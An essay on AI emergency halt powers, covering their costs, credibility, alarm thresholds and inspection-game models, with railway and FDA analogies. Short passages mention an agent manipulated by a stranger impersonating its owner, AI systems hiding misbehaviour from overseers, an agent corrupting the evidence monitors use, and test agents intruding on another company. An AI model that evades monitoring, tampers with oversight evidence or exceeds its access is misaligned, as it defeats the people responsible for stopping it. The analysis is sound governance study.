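# Emergency halt powers for AI systems: what they cost to use, when they are believed, and how often they are used

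## What an emergency halt power is, and what it costs

An emergency halt power is the authority to stop or restrict an AI system, or the training of one, when it threatens serious harm. Legislators and newspapers usually call it a "kill switch". The idea is much older than AI. British law has required some kind of passenger alarm on long-distance trains since 1868, and factory machines commonly have stop buttons. Using such a power nearly always imposes a cost on someone. Much of the argument over AI halts is about who bears that cost and how much it deters both unjustified and justified halts.

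A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Its weights are the numbers that determine what it produces from a given input, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. Inference is running the model on an input to generate an output. A training run is one long computing job, often lasting weeks or months, in which the developer repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples. An AI agent is a system that uses tools and carries out complex tasks with little or no human oversight. These definitions mostly follow the glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). The glossary in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) extends "frontier AI" to the agents and robots that run on such models. Stopping a model also stops these and anything else that depends on it.

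### Authority and capability

A halt power is the right, under a law, a contract or a company's own rules, to make a system stop. A halt capability is the technical and organisational means of stopping it. With AI, the two often belong to different parties, and either can exist without the other. They are easy to confuse because a button on a wall combines them.

Companies have the authority to switch off the AI agents they run, but they often lack the capability. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software firm Kiteworks, cited in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Someone can also have the capability without the authority. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies stop dangerous machines, describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over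 its administrative privileges on the instructions of a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, treats capability and authority in separate subsections.

Perez also tried to measure whether authority or capability is missing in practice. He had language models from two rival laboratories independently code about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and kept 1,213 of them. In roughly 80% of these, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring mostly lacked authority, meaning someone had a practical way to intervene but no clear right to use it. Cases involving vehicles, robots and agents mostly lacked the capability. Machine coding of news-style incident reports is imprecise, so the direction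 of this result is more reliable than the exact share.

A halt can be narrow or very wide. It can stop:

- one capability, as when a developer blocks requests about breaking into computers and leaves everything else working
- some users' access, by account, by country or by type of customer
- all inference, so that nobody gets an answer from the model, although the weights still exist
- a training run, which no customer need notice, and which the developer can usually resume later from a saved copy of the weights
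- a whole project, meaning the staff, the chips and the plans as well as any single model.

A halt aimed at some users can spread to all of them if the developer cannot block access selectively. The U.S. order of June 2026 against Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 covered only foreign nationals, but the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone.

The invoker is the person or body that decides to use a halt power. The developer is the obvious candidate because it has the weights, the engineers and the logs. A government can order the developer to act. A cloud company or an electricity supplier can cut off the machines even if it knows very little about what they are running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes this kind of shutdown as fairly straightforward while the AI stays inside data centres, and contrasts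 it with the case where many copies have spread to consumer hardware or a network of hijacked computers.

An automatic rule can also trigger a halt without anyone deciding at the time, as when a chemical plant's safety system closes valves once a reading crosses a threshold. A rival state might try to stop another country's project by threats or sabotage, with some capability but no recognised authority. For AI agents, Perez says that the developer, the business that deploys the system and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of it, but none of them can stop all of it. Sometimes the victim has to intervene, as in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stopped an intrusion without knowing that it came from OpenAI's test agents.

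### The three costs

A train's emergency alarm shows the costs on a small scale. Section 22 of the *Regulation of Railways Act 1868* required an alarm on every passenger train that ran more than twenty miles without stopping. It penalised any company that failed to provide one and any passenger who used it "without reasonable and sufficient cause".

The invocation cost, *k*, is the burden that using the power places on the invoker. On Greater Anglia, a train operator in the east of England, a passenger who pulls the alarm without an emergency risks a fine of up to £1,000. In Ireland, the maximum penalty under the *Railway Safety Act 2005* is a €3,000 fine, a month in prison, or both. For a government agency, *k* includes the work of investigating before it acts and following a procedure, as well as the risk of a lawsuit and political blame if the system turns out to have been safe.

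A halt also has a public cost, *C*, which falls on everyone who depends on the thing that has stopped. *Warning from Greater Anglia about emergency cord pulling* (Holden, 2019) explains that on the company's trains the alarm applied the brakes at once. The driver could not override it and had to go back through the train, find the source and reset it, while other services on the line waited. The East Anglian Daily Times reported that between 1 April and 4 September 2021, 89 alarms caused 1,032 minutes of delay, or between eleven and twelve minutes per alarm, and nine cancellations.

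For AI, *C* depends on how much other work runs on the model. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio told ITPro that a sudden shutdown could disrupt business workflows overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expected smaller companies to suffer more, since they are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models. Both men's firms sell security products and may benefit from companies worrying about this, but the mechanism is plausible. The Indian Express (2026) also describes a risk to power grids and financial systems, where an abrupt stop could spread from one system to the next.

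Stopping can also cause damage. A refinery holds hot material under pressure, and Perez points out that cutting the power without regard to that can cause the release the operator wanted to prevent. He sees a similar problem with AI agents, because a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent.

The developer's loss, *H*, is the revenue, customers and lead over rivals that the halted company loses. The railway comparison is weakest here. When one train stands still for twelve minutes, the operator has to deal with cancelled services, but no competitor permanently overtakes it. An AI developer may well fear that a halt of a few months would let a rival do so.

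*C* can be large when *H* is small, and vice versa. Stopping a training run may cost the developer a great deal, but it does the public almost no harm at the time because nobody uses the model yet. Cutting off a cheap model that half a country's small businesses rely on could cost the developer little and do the public great harm.

It also matters who bears *k*, *C* and *H*. A government that halts a developer bears *k* directly, feels *C* mainly through angry citizens, and doesn't bear *H*. A developer that halts itself bears both *k* and *H*. Greater Anglia says that some train passengers pull the alarm because they have slept past their station. Without a fine, such a passenger would lose almost nothing by delaying everybody else. The fine makes him take some account of the delay.

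Although the fine exempts genuine emergencies, a penalty for false halts (stopping something that was safe) also adds to the cost of justified ones, because a passenger who smells smoke has to guess how somebody will later judge what was "reasonable". Lawmakers choose the size of the penalty and can get it wrong through neglect. *Train Stopping May Cost £25*, a 1965 article in the New Zealand newspaper Press, reported that the British penalty for needlessly pulling the cord had stayed at £5 since 1868. Prices had risen several-fold in that time, so this part of *k* had been shrinking in real terms for decades.

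### What makes a halt power credible

A halt power can affect developers even if nobody uses it, because they may change their behaviour to avoid a halt. This depends on the power's credibility, which is how far those subject to it believe that the invoker would use it if its trigger occurred. The trigger is the event or finding that permits or requires a halt.

A threat to halt is credible if the invoker can carry it out, the invoker is willing to accept both *k* and *C*, and the developer believes that careful conduct will spare it from a halt. Without that last belief, the threat frightens the developer but doesn't make it more careful. A developer that expects a halt whatever it does, because the government is hostile or because nobody can tell safe systems from dangerous ones, gains nothing by spending on safeguards. It might do better to hide its problems and earn what it can before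 the order comes.

The costs affect these parts differently, which is largely why the subject is difficult. A high *k* makes the invoker less willing to act, and a developer that sees this will discount the threat. But a high *k* also deters halts that an official might order on a whim or for political advantage, so a careful developer has more reason to expect the government to leave it alone. A high *C* mostly just reduces willingness, since a government will hesitate to stop a model if doing so would interrupt its own hospitals. A high *H* makes the threat more serious for the developer.

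### Why a power may go unused

Suppose a government acquires a halt power and hardly uses it for ten years. One explanation is that the threat of a halt led developers to keep their systems well away from the trigger. Another is that no emergency would have arisen even without the power. The third is that emergencies did arise, but nobody dared to use the power because the evidence was unclear, *k* was too high, or everyone waited for someone else to act.

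A little arithmetic shows why the number of uses can't settle which of these is true. Let *N* be the number of emergencies that would have arisen without the power, *d* the share of them that the threat prevents, *u* the share of the rest in which somebody actually orders a halt, and *F* the number of false halts. Then

uses = *N* × (1 − *d*) × *u* + *F*.

Suppose *F* is zero in three invented histories. In the first, there are 100 potential emergencies, and the threat of a halt prevents 99 of them and a halt is used in the other. In the second, there is one potential emergency, the threat doesn't prevent it, and a halt is used. In the third, there are 100 emergencies, the threat prevents none of them, and a halt is used in only one, leaving 99 missed halts (failures to stop a dangerous system). Each history contains one use, so someone who sees only the count can't tell them apart.

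False halts also make the count harder to interpret, because similar totals can describe very different situations. A 1938 newspaper item in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, reported about 200 cord-pulls a year on British railways, the great majority of them in genuine distress. In 2018 Greater Anglia alone counted 219 malicious ones, according to Holden. Changes in traffic affect the count too. BBC News, in *Train emergency alarm delays rise as more passengers call for help*, cites official figures of 1.8 billion rail journeys in Great Britain in the year to March 2019, double the number 20 years earlier. Alarms could have doubled over that period without passengers becoming more willing to pull them.

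People can die because nobody uses a halt power, even where *k* is close to zero. In February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and none pressed the marked stop button, which anyone may press in an emergency. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents are little evidence about campaigns, but they do show that a low *k* does not guarantee use. Washington's transit authority had earlier chosen not to publicise its escalator buttons because it feared pranks, and it ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider.

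Telling the three explanations apart requires counting emergencies as well as halts, because a count of halts alone misses the emergencies in which nobody halted. Aviation has counted both for one manoeuvre, the go-around. The rules require pilots to break off an unstable approach to the runway and go around, but a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites found that they do so in only about 3% of such approaches.

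The evidence for AI is less clear. The incidents in Perez's 80% figure include many deepfakes and frauds, which few people would want an emergency power used against, so they are weak evidence of whether an invoker would act in a catastrophe. Incidents may also become harder to count. Perez, following the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, argues that a more capable system would be better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch, and might limit itself to what they will miss. Visible warnings could then become rarer even as the danger grew, which would make a quiet decade even harder to interpret.

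Raising the cost of a halt should make frivolous halts rarer, but it may also make necessary ones rarer. Once developers notice that, they stop taking the threat of a halt seriously. This raises the question of whether halts can be costly enough to be rare while developers still believe the threat.

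## When a halt is worth what it costs

How rare halts should be depends on how likely an emergency must be before stopping the system does less harm than letting it run. Weather forecasters have a formula for almost the same problem, which road crews face when deciding whether to grit a road that may not freeze.

### The threshold

The formula comes from the cost-loss model, in which someone either pays a fixed amount to protect against bad weather or risks a larger loss. In *Predictability and economic value*, a paper for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Richardson traces the model to work by Ångström in 1922. If protection costs $5, the possible loss is $100 and the chance of bad weather is 10%, going unprotected costs $10 on average, so protection is cheaper. The two options cost the same when the chance is 5%, which is the cost of protection divided by the possible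 loss.

Protection often saves only part of what is at risk. *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001) therefore splits the loss into a part that protective action can save and a part that it can't, and divides the cost of protection by the first part only.

The same reasoning works for a halt. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence so far, that there is a real emergency. If the invoker lets the system run, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A halt incurs the public cost and the invocation cost whatever happens, and some of the harm may occur anyway, so its expected total is *C* + *k* + *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L*. Halting is cheaper when

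*p* × *e* × *L* > *C* + *k*,

which means that *p* has to exceed a threshold of

(*C* + *k*) / (*e* × *L*).

The developer's loss, *H*, is missing because an outside invoker doesn't bear it. A developer deciding whether to halt its own system would also count *H*, so it would want stronger evidence.

Suppose an emergency would do $10 billion of harm, and a halt would prevent all of it but cost the public $500 million. If *k* is $95 million, the threshold is $595 million divided by $10 billion, or about 6%. If *k* is $950 million, the threshold is 14.5%. If *k* is $95 million but the halt would prevent only half the harm, the threshold is about 12%.

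With thresholds this low, an invoker will often halt systems that are probably safe. People who use weather forecasts routinely act on similar odds. Richardson lists ratios of cost to loss from studies of real decisions: 2–5% for orchard owners, 1–12% for loading fuel onto aircraft and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, gives 1–20% as typical for severe weather.

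Forecasters can check their probabilities against a long record, which is a big advantage. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an event that half the runs of a forecasting model predict but that happens only 40% of the time. A forecaster who knows this can report 40%. There is no comparable record of AI emergencies, so *p* is partly a guess, and an error of a few percentage points could reverse the decision.

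### What an alarm is worth

An invoker usually starts with an alarm and has to work out the probability from it. Suppose that real emergencies occur in one of every 1,000 system-weeks (a system-week is one system running for one week). A monitor detects 90% of them, but it also raises a false alarm in 1% of the weeks when nothing is wrong. In 100,000 system-weeks there would be 100 emergencies, and the monitor would detect 90. It would also raise 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 weeks. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms would be real, or about 8%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

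(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083.

Suppose a second, independent monitor with the same error rates is also checked. It would raise the alarm in 81 of the 90 real emergencies and in only about ten of the 999 false alarms, so if both monitors raise the alarm, the probability that the emergency is real rises to about 89%.

| Invocation cost, *k* | Effectiveness, *e* | Threshold | Halt after one alarm (8%)? | Halt after two (89%)? |
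|---|---|---|---|---|
| $95 million | 1 | 6% | Yes | Yes |
| $950 million | 1 | 14.5% | No | Yes |
| $95 million | 0.5 | 12% | No | Yes |
| $950 million | 0.5 | 29% | No | Yes |

The second alarm is this informative only if the monitors are independent. Two monitors that read the same logs, or run on the same model, tend to make the same mistakes. If the second confirmed half of the first's false alarms, the probability of a real emergency after both alarms would be only 14%, just short of the threshold for the higher *k*. Perez also warns that a capable agent could corrupt the evidence used to decide whether to stop it. A monitor that detected 90% of emergencies in testing might then do much worse in a real one.

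When emergencies are rare, the false-alarm rate matters more than the detection rate. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) worked this out for software that watches computers for intruders. It assumed a million log entries a day and two intrusions, each affecting about ten entries. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms at that rate. In the halt example, one alarm justifies a halt only if the false-alarm rate is below about 1.4% at the lower *k*, or about 0.5% at the higher *k*.

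In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether acting on alarms is worthwhile for robots. They saved the state of simulated robots at intervals during a task and ran 128,340 replays from those points, with and without a recovery manoeuvre. They then calculated the loss from stopping and starting again. Even if a detector spotted every failure immediately, needless restarts would lose more than early stops saved once it interrupted more than 2.0–3.3% of the attempts that would have succeeded. Real monitors passed 61 of 75 checks based on the usual measures of accuracy and timing, but none of 15 checks on whether acting on their alarms lost less than never intervening.

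A missed failure did little harm in those simulations, since the robot only wasted time until the attempt timed out. In an AI emergency, *L* could be enormous, and a larger *L* makes more false alarms tolerable. Still, the result is a good reason not to choose a monitor on its accuracy scores alone.

### Waiting, irreversible harm and very large losses

The invoker can also wait for more evidence before deciding whether to halt. After the first alarm in the example, with *k* at $95 million and a fully effective halt, halting at once has an expected net benefit of about $231 million (8.3% of $10 billion, minus the $595 million cost). Waiting for the second monitor, and halting only if it agrees, is worth about $694 million if no harm occurs in the meantime, because it avoids nearly all the false halts. This advantage shrinks as more of the harm occurs before the second monitor reports, and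 it disappears when that share reaches about 62%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses similar "waiting-time policies" for responding to network alarms.

Delay can also make the halt less effective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that harmful effects may by then have spread beyond the reach of the available safeguards. If *e* falls from 1 to 0.5 during the wait, the threshold doubles from 6% to 12%, so the invoker needs much stronger evidence to justify the halt. Procedure also takes time, and Perez argues that existing institutions are weak against catastrophes that unfold too quickly for a court or agency to build a record.

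Irreversible harm is usually a reason to act early, because a developer can restart a halted model but can't undo deaths. However, *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2014), a study of drug regulation, argues that a regulator that decides repeatedly should prefer an uncertain risk to a well-established one of the same expected size, because it can learn and change course. That reason to wait makes sense for a drug whose harms appear patient by patient, but it's much less convincing if the first clear sign of danger could be the catastrophe itself.

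Very large losses are also difficult to handle with the basic cost-loss model. Richardson notes that the model assumes that every consequence has a numerical value and that the user cares only about the long-run average. Course notes for the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* warn that a small chance of catastrophe may not exceed the threshold for acting, even though the catastrophe could ruin the client. An invoker could allow for this by setting *L* higher than the financial loss alone, but the answer is then very sensitive to the value chosen.

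If *L* in the example were $10 trillion instead of $10 billion, the threshold would drop to about 0.006%. The monitor misses a tenth of emergencies, so the chance of an emergency is about 0.01% even in a week with no alarm. The rule would therefore recommend halting every system every week. Ignoring probabilities and choosing the option with the least bad worst case would also mean halting every week, as long as a halt would save more than it costs. Two people who disagree this much about *L* won't agree about when to halt, however good the monitor is.

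### Who gets blamed

At the lower *k*, an invoker who follows the rule halts on every alarm, and about eleven in twelve of those halts are false. Each false halt was still the right decision on the evidence. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* reports a similar argument by the political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Michael Ting that withdrawing a drug doesn't necessarily mean the regulator was wrong to approve it, since the approval process may have had no way of detecting the harm.

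The public may be less forgiving, and may not blame officials equally for false and missed halts. Suppose an official cares only about blame and expects none for a correct decision. This official halts at a probability of 10% if a missed halt would bring nine times as much blame as a false one, but waits until 90% if the ratio is reversed. Neither threshold depends on *C* or *L*. A successful halt may also look like a false one, because the harm never happens and critics can say there was no emergency.

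Some of the best evidence comes from the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Approving a dangerous drug is like a missed halt, and refusing a good one is like a false halt. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that the FDA gives far too much weight to the first error, partly to avoid blame.

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page on a website critical of the agency, quotes Henry Miller, a former FDA official. Miller recalled that in the early 1980s his team was ready to recommend approval of a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, saying "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". Pandolfi, in *The Invisible Graveyard*, quotes a former commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, who could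 not find one case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, although hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. Both accounts are officials' recollections, quoted by writers who think the agency is too slow, so they are better evidence of how some officials saw their incentives than of how large an effect those incentives had.

Some evidence also suggests that the FDA is not simply biased towards caution. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes critics who blamed the FDA for leaving unsafe drugs on the market, as well as patient groups and investors who blamed it for being slow. The FDA also sped up its reviews under pressure. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that after Congress introduced deadlines and fees in 1992, the median time to approve a standard drug fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003.

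Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, looked for the approval standard that would minimise the expected harm from approving drugs that don't work and rejecting drugs that do. Regulators conventionally accept a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass its trial. An earlier version of the study put the best figure at 27.9% for pancreatic cancer and below 2.5% for less deadly conditions such as prostate cancer. On this calculation, the usual standard is much too cautious for some diseases and too lenient for others.

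Regulators and manufacturers often seem slow to withdraw a drug once it is on sale. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) identified 95 drugs withdrawn at least partly because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 47% were not withdrawn anywhere until more than two years after the first reported death, and the delay had not shortened over 60 years. Some of this delay may have been reasonable, since one reported death rarely proves that the drug was responsible. The study also leaves out drugs that were never withdrawn.

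But withdrawing a drug can also do harm. The harms listed in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* include reduced public confidence in medicines, the loss of drugs that work, and lost revenue for manufacturers. Even a warning can meet resistance. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, the FDA wanted to add a warning about heart risks to the label of the painkiller rofecoxib, but the industry objected and negotiations took over a year.

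Both patterns plausibly arise because officials find it safer to leave things as they are. Doing nothing keeps a drug off the market before approval and on it afterwards. Halting a widely used AI model is more like withdrawing a drug, so missed halts may be more common than unnecessary ones. Stopping a training run is closer to withholding approval, because nobody depends on the model yet. This is only an analogy, and a single AI disaster could change whom the public blames.

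### Should halting be costly on purpose?

Lawmakers can raise *k* by requiring more evidence or more signatures, or by punishing misuse. One argument for doing so is that the person who invokes a halt often doesn't bear *C*. An official who cares about the harm at stake but ignores the cost to users will halt when *p* exceeds *k* / (*e* × *L*). In the example, with *k* at $95 million and *e* at 1, that threshold is just under 1%, which is far too low. Raising *k* to $500 million, the same as *C*, would make this official wait until *p* reaches 5%, which is where a halt becomes justified if only the public cost is counted.

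A higher *k* also deters self-interested halts. Someone who would gain $50 million from falsely halting a competitor's system would do it if halting were free, but not if it cost $95 million. A demanding procedure could also discourage weak requests for a halt, so that more of the remaining ones concern real emergencies. The reasoning follows Carpenter and Ting (2007), who argue in *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas* that a regulator's errors depend on which cases firms choose to submit, and that firms choose partly by anticipating what the regulator will do.

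But an honest official who already takes *C* into account faces the same extra cost. Raising *k* from $95 million to $950 million moves this official's threshold from 6% to 14.5%, although the danger to the public hasn't changed. Some of *k* pays for useful investigation, but a fine only transfers money, and blame doesn't make the halt more expensive for society. Raising the threshold because of either makes an honest official wait for no good reason.

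Sparing invokers whose halts turn out to be justified barely changes the threshold for halting. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) gives a version of the cost-loss rule in which acting can cost different amounts depending on whether the feared event happens. Under that rule, if the invoker bears the $950 million only when the halt turns out to be false, the threshold is still about 13%, because most halts at that probability are false anyway. Punishing only careless or dishonest false halts would do less damage, but honest invokers, like the train passenger who smells smoke, would still have to guess how others will judge them.

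Leaving aside any effect on developers, the damage from a high *k* depends mostly on whether better evidence can arrive in time. Over the 100,000 system-weeks in the example, halting on the first alarm stops 90 emergencies and 999 safe systems. Halting only after a second, independent alarm stops 81 emergencies and about ten safe systems. If the harm hasn't started by the second alarm, waiting is better on these numbers, because it avoids 989 false halts and misses nine more emergencies. But if there is no second monitor, or the harm would be over before that monitor could raise an alarm, an invoker facing a *k* of $950 million never halts and misses all 100 emergencies.

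## When a threatened halt changes a developer's behaviour

The calculations so far assumed that the power to order a halt doesn't affect how often emergencies happen. But some emergencies happen because a developer skipped tests or ignored a warning, and a credible threat of a halt can prevent those.

The threat of a halt influences the people who run the company but has no effect on a malfunctioning system. If carelessness caused 40 of every 100 emergencies, a threat that made every developer careful would prevent those 40, but someone would still have to use the power to stop the other 60.

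### A threat the regulator would rather not carry out

Suppose a regulator discovers that a developer has cut corners on a widely used model. As before, an emergency would do $10 billion of harm and a halt would cost the public $500 million. The regulator has already paid for its investigation, and it puts the chance of an emergency at 4%. Letting the model run would therefore cost $400 million on average, which is $100 million less than a halt. The regulator wanted the developer to expect a halt, because that might have kept it careful. Now that the developer has been careless anyway, the regulator would rather not order one.

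The economist Thomas Schelling described this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). People often threaten to do something they would prefer not to do when the time comes. To be believed, they have to give up some of their freedom to back down. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment similarly, as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or would leave one much worse off. A legislature could bind the regulator by requiring it to halt any model whose developer skipped certain tests.

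Schelling also discussed threats that leave something to chance, where the threatener creates a risk it doesn't fully control. Suppose every case of carelessness goes to an independent panel that orders a halt one time in ten. If a halt costs the developer $2 billion, carelessness costs it $200 million on average, more than the $100 million it might save by cutting corners. The average cost to the public is only $50 million per careless developer. The threat works only if the regulator can't call off the panel, since otherwise the developer will expect the regulator to do so.

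Reinhard Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978) gives a reason to doubt that a regulator could deter other developers by halting the first few careless ones. A chain has shops in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The chain earns 5 units in a town if the rival stays out, 2 if it tolerates the rival and 0 if it starts a price war. In the twentieth town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will tolerate the rival. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore can't affect the twentieth, so the chain will tolerate the rival there too, and the argument repeats for each earlier town back to the first. If the rivals are developers and the price war is a halt, then by the same reasoning no developer should believe the threat.

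Selten accepted the logic but thought a sensible chain would still fight early on. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that this can be rational if the rivals aren't sure of the chain's motives. Even a small chance that the chain likes price wars can be enough. A regulator may similarly gain from an expensive early halt if developers don't know how much it minds the expense.

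*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, 1977) argues that a government that chooses the best policy at each moment can do worse than one that follows a fixed rule, a related problem now known as time inconsistency. In one example, nobody should build on a flood plain, but if people do, the government's best choice is to pay for flood defences. People who foresee this will build. An AI developer could exploit the same problem by getting its model into hospitals and payment systems before anyone examines it. If that raised *C* from $500 million to $2 billion, a regulator that had already finished its investigation would need a 20% chance of an emergency to justify a halt, instead of 5%.

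In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon compared two ways for a government to show that it means what it says. It can tie its hands, such as by making a public pledge that would be embarrassing to break, or it can sink costs, such as by paying to mobilise troops. In the example, a regulator that had pledged to order the halt would do so if it considered the blame for breaking its pledge worse than losing $100 million. Money already spent on a shutdown team wouldn't affect that decision unless it made the halt cheaper, but it might persuade developers that the regulator took the danger seriously. Fearon concluded that leaders generally do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely if the other side doesn't give way. Similarly, a regulator with tied hands would sometimes have to order a halt that it knew would do more harm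 than good.

A promise to spare careful developers must also be credible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a similar problem, how the United States could reassure its rivals that it wouldn't exploit a decisive advantage in AI. It distinguishes costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", which make the feared action difficult or impossible. A law that forbade halts without evidence of specific failings would be a weak foreclosure guarantee.

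### The inspection game

So far we have assumed that the regulator already knows about the developer's carelessness. Usually it has to look for it, which is expensive. The regulator can't use the cost-loss model to decide how often to look, because the developer's behaviour depends on what it expects the regulator to do.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, called the mistake of overlooking how others respond to one's choices the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". The name refers to the castaway, who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint. In Tsebelis's example, deciding to go out without an umbrella doesn't change the chance of rain, but if drivers decide not to speed, the police have less reason to patrol.

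Game theorists call this kind of situation an inspection game. The subject began with arms control problems in the 1960s and spread to auditing and environmental surveillance, according to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002). In a version for AI halts, a developer decides each year whether to be careful, and a regulator decides whether to examine it. Carelessness is worth *g* to the developer, in money saved or time gained on rivals. If the regulator examines a careless developer, it halts the system and the developer loses *H*. Every examination costs the regulator *k*, but the public loses *C* only if the regulator orders a halt. If the regulator doesn't examine a careless developer, the harm *L* follows.

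| | Regulator examines | Regulator doesn't examine |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | Developer gets 0, regulator gets −*k* | Both get 0 |
| Careless developer | Developer gets *g* − *H*, regulator gets −*k* − *C* | Developer gets *g*, regulator gets −*L* |

This regulator counts the public's losses as its own. The table also assumes that examinations are always accurate and that a halt prevents all the harm.

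When *H* is larger than *g*, and *L* is larger than *C* + *k*, no combination of fixed choices is stable. If the regulator always examined, every developer would be careful, and the regulator would be wasting *k*. If it stopped examining, developers would become careless, and it would have to start again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side varies its behaviour at a rate that leaves the other with no reason to prefer either choice.

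Let *x* be the share of developers that the regulator examines. A careless developer expects to get *g* − *x* × *H*, and a careful one gets 0. These are equal when

*x* = *g* / *H*.

Let *y* be the share of developers that are careless. An examination costs the regulator *k* + *y* × *C* on average, and not examining costs *y* × *L*. These are equal when

*y* = *k* / (*L* − *C*).

Suppose *g* is $100 million, *H* is $2 billion and, as before, *L* is $10 billion and *C* is $500 million. The regulator then examines 5% of developers. The share of developers who are careless is 1% if *k* is $95 million and 10% if *k* is $950 million.

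In these formulas, each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. If *H* doubles, developers take more care at first, but the regulator then finds less carelessness and examines less often, until developers face the same expected penalty as before and are just as careless. Tsebelis proved the equivalent result for crime, where a larger penalty reduces policing and leaves the crime rate unchanged. Rewarding good behaviour has the same effect in his model. If a subsidy for safety work halved *g*, the regulator would examine half as often, and just as many developers would be careless.

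Halts occur when the regulator examines a careless developer, so their frequency is *x* × *y*. That is one developer in 2,000 a year at the lower *k* and one in 200 at the higher *k*. Making the power more expensive to invoke therefore makes halts more frequent, because more developers become careless while the examination rate stays the same. This holds until *k* passes *L* − *C*, which is $9.5 billion here. Above that, an examination costs more than it could save, so the regulator never uses the power and every developer is careless.

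| *k* | *H* | Examined | Careless | Halted | Regulator's average loss per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $95 million | $2 billion | 5% | 1% | 0.05% | $100 million |
| $950 million | $2 billion | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | $1 billion |
| $950 million | $4 billion | 2.5% | 10% | 0.25% | $1 billion |
| $9.6 billion | $2 billion | 0% | 100% | 0% | $10 billion |

A high *k* can do a lot of damage even when the regulator rarely pays it, as the last column shows. Raising *k* from $95 million to $950 million adds only about $43 million to the average amount spent on examinations. Nearly all of the extra $900 million is harm from careless developers that the regulator didn't examine.

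These numbers are probably too favourable to the regulator, because carelessness doesn't always end in disaster. If it did one time in ten, the average harm from a careless developer would be $1 billion. Then 19% of developers would be careless at the lower *k*, and at the higher *k* the regulator would never examine anyone. Carelessness would also be more common if officials didn't fully feel the public's losses. If they felt only a tenth of *L* and *C* but all of *k*, carelessness at the lower *k* would rise from 1% to 10%.

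A developer also weakens the threat by becoming indispensable. If *C* were $5 billion, the share of careless developers at the higher *k* would rise from 10% to 19%. If *g* were larger than *H*, perhaps because a few months' lead would decide who dominated the market, even the certainty of being examined wouldn't deter carelessness.

A larger penalty does improve behaviour if the inspector keeps it. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) analysed ticket checks on public transport in Munich, where the operator collects the fines. In his model, the share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so doubling the fine halves fare-dodging. An AI regulator doesn't receive the revenue a developer loses in a halt. It could also impose a fine, but collecting $500 million from each careless developer it caught would reduce carelessness at the higher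 *k* only from 10% to 9.5%, because the fine would add little to what the regulator already gains from preventing the harm.

### Committing to examine

If the regulator could commit to examining 6% of developers, chosen at random, whatever it expected to find, carelessness would cost a developer $120 million on average and gain it $100 million, so every developer would be careful. The regulator would spend an average of $5.7 million per developer at the lower *k*, compared with a loss of $100 million without the commitment. At the higher *k*, it would spend $57 million instead of losing $1 billion. There would be no halts in either case.

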